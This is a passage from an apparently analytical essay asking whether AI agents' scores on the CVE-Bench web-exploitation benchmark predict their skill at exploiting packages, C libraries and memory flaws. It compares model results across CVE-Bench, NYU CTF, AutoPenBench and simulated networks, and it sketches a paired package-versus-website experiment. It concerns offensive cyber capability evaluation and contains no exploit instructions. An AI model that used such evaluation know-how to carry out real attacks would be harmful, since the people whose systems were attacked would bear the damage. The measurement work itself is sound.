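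Three of CVE-Bench's 40 targets are classed as libraries or packages, and one target is llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running language models. The agents still attack a running service, and if it has no ordinary web pages, they also get basic instructions for using it. The service already determines how outside input reaches the code, so even these tasks don't test whether an agent can write a program that calls the vulnerable code.

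The clearest evidence about memory comes from one of OpenAI's simulated networks. The agent had to notice that a web server was running a modified program, find a copy of that program elsewhere on the network, work out its flaw from the compiled code, and take over the server. GPT-5.3-Codex did this without help. Earlier models succeeded only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses that the exploit needed. GPT-5.2-Codex failed the scenario despite scoring 87% on CVE-Bench.

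GPT-5.5 had similar difficulty when searching for flaws in real software. OpenAI reports that the model could search widely but struggled to choose which leads to pursue and to turn crashes into controlled primitives, and that it never completed a full attack on its own. OpenAI likewise describes the next model, GPT-5.6, in its system card as better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks.

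Skill at exploiting websites probably carries over better to JavaScript and Python packages than to C and C++ libraries, because websites and packages share many types of flaw, including path traversal and command injection. The agent still has to write code that calls the vulnerable package, but with a C library it may also have to manipulate the program's memory.

### Which models have both kinds of score?

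OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives results for two models on the web test and on tests that cover other software.

| Test | Information | Scaffold | Attempts | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench, version 1.0 | Goals only, no source code | Not described | Average of 3 | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | A goal for each network | Not described | At least one success in 16 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
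| Irregular's exploitation challenges | Not described | Irregular's own for GPT-5.2-Codex, Codex for GPT-5.3-Codex | Average of several | 75% | 72% |

The second and third tests are imperfect measures of skill beyond websites. Several of the simulated networks include a vulnerable website, and Irregular describes its challenges only as covering reverse engineering, finding flaws and developing exploits, which doesn't rule out websites.

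Fan and colleagues' four models allow a better-controlled comparison because each ran in the same simple scaffold, adapted from Mini-SWE-Agent, and made 16 separate attempts at every task. The table shows the average success rate for one attempt. NYU CTF is a set of 200 puzzles from university hacking competitions, and AutoPenBench has 33 vulnerable machines to break into.

| Model | CVE-Bench 2.1, no description | CVE-Bench 2.1, with description | NYU CTF | AutoPenBench |
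|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% | 26.1% | 30.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.7% | 16.8% | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 17.7% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% | 16.9% | 14.5% | 34.4% |

Both of the other tests include websites. NYU CTF has web puzzles, and most of the 11 real flaws in AutoPenBench are in web servers and web applications, though others are in the file-sharing program Samba and in sudo.

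Six models are too few to answer the question, and none of them is among the leaders on ExploitGym or ExploitBench. AISI has tested two of those leaders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but its tests don't separate websites from other software. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on AISI's puzzles, while Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company in 3 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 2. OpenAI's system card gives GPT-5.5's figure as 1 in 10. The models were close by either count, but Mythos Preview was far ahead on ExploitBench.

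### Do the rankings agree?

Kimi-K2.5 came first on all of Fan and colleagues' tests, but the order of the other three models changed from test to test. Qwen3-235B was second on CVE-Bench without descriptions and a distant last on AutoPenBench.

ExploitBench later tested successors of two of these models. Kimi K2.6 triggered more flaws than MiniMax M2.7, and their predecessors ranked in the same order on CVE-Bench. Neither did more than trigger flaws, so this comparison can't show whether web scores predict the ability to control memory.

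OpenAI's two models rank in the same order on CVE-Bench and the simulated networks, but in the opposite order on Irregular's challenges. Irregular's result may be due to the different scaffolds, and the three-point gap on CVE-Bench is about one task out of 34.

CVE-Bench 1.0 therefore no longer distinguished two models that differed clearly on the simulated networks. It also can't show much further improvement, since a perfect model would score only 10 points higher than GPT-5.3-Codex. On ExploitGym, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra exploited about seven times as many flaws as GPT-5.4. The corrected CVE-Bench may distinguish strong models better if version 1.0 counted some failed attempts as successes.

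CVE-Bench is too hard to distinguish the weaker models. Without descriptions, the four open-weight models scored within about five points of one another on it, or roughly two tasks, although their AutoPenBench scores ranged from 13% to 53%.

A test can show little difference between models because it is easy, whether or not it involves websites. In Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, GPT-5.5-Cyber leads GPT-5.5 on two tests of non-web software, by about 4 points on CyberGym and about 14 on ExploitGym. CyberGym was already easy for both models, so it showed less of the difference between them.

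### What can such a comparison show?

A model's percentages on two different tests can't show which kind of software is harder for it. GPT-4o's best score on CVE-Bench was 13%, but it reproduced at least 59% of the flaws in Lotfi and colleagues' mixed set, where it could look up public exploits. This gap comes more from differences between the tests than from differences between the kinds of software. Nie and colleagues also found that researchers often assess security agents in ways that don't allow comparison.

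Rankings are more informative, because a harder test lowers every model's score but needn't change their order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and opposite rankings give −1.

Across the four models Fan and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between CVE-Bench and AutoPenBench scores is 0.2 when the agents get no descriptions and 0.8 when they do, so the conclusion depends heavily on the setting. Even 0.8 is weak evidence, because two random rankings of four models would agree at least that well one time in six.

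Testing more models would make the result less sensitive to chance, but a high correlation could still be misleading. If the models range from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, the newer ones will probably score higher on every test, and a model's release date might predict its ranking as well as its web score does. Comparing models that score about the same on websites would be more useful. If their scores on libraries differ widely, the web score doesn't measure something important for exploiting libraries.

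### An experiment that would answer the question

CVE-GENIE did better on libraries and frameworks than on web applications. This is the closest result to a direct comparison, but it covers only one system, so it can't show whether systems that do better on web applications also do better on other software. The flaws in the two groups were also not matched.

A better experiment would test the same flaw in a package and in a website. A tester could give an agent the pantry-notes package by itself and, in a separate task, a website that uses pantry-notes to show visitors their notes. Both tasks would come with the same description, source code and budget, and the tester would install the software for both. The agent would have to read a random secret from a file outside the notes folder, using the package's public functions in the first task and the website in the second.

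A third version would supply the package and a short program that calls it. If agents succeeded on this version but failed when given only the package, writing that program must have been the obstacle. If they failed both versions but succeeded on the website, they probably depended on web tools or on familiar kinds of web page.

The test would need many such flaws. Suppose an agent exploits 60% of the packages and 45% of the websites. With 40 separate flaws of each kind, the 15-point gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily produce it. With 200 of each, the standard error falls to about 5 points. Using the same flaws in both forms should reduce the standard error further, because some flaws are hard to exploit in either form.

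The flaws would have to be unpublished or newer than the models, and each model would need several attempts in the same scaffold. The test should include at least a dozen models, several of them with similar web scores.

Memory flaws need a separate comparison because web applications written in PHP or JavaScript seldom have them. The tester could put a flawed C library behind a website, supply the same library with only a driver, and require the agent to take control of the program in both cases. If an agent did well on the pantry-notes tasks but failed both of these, that would show that memory flaws were its main difficulty.
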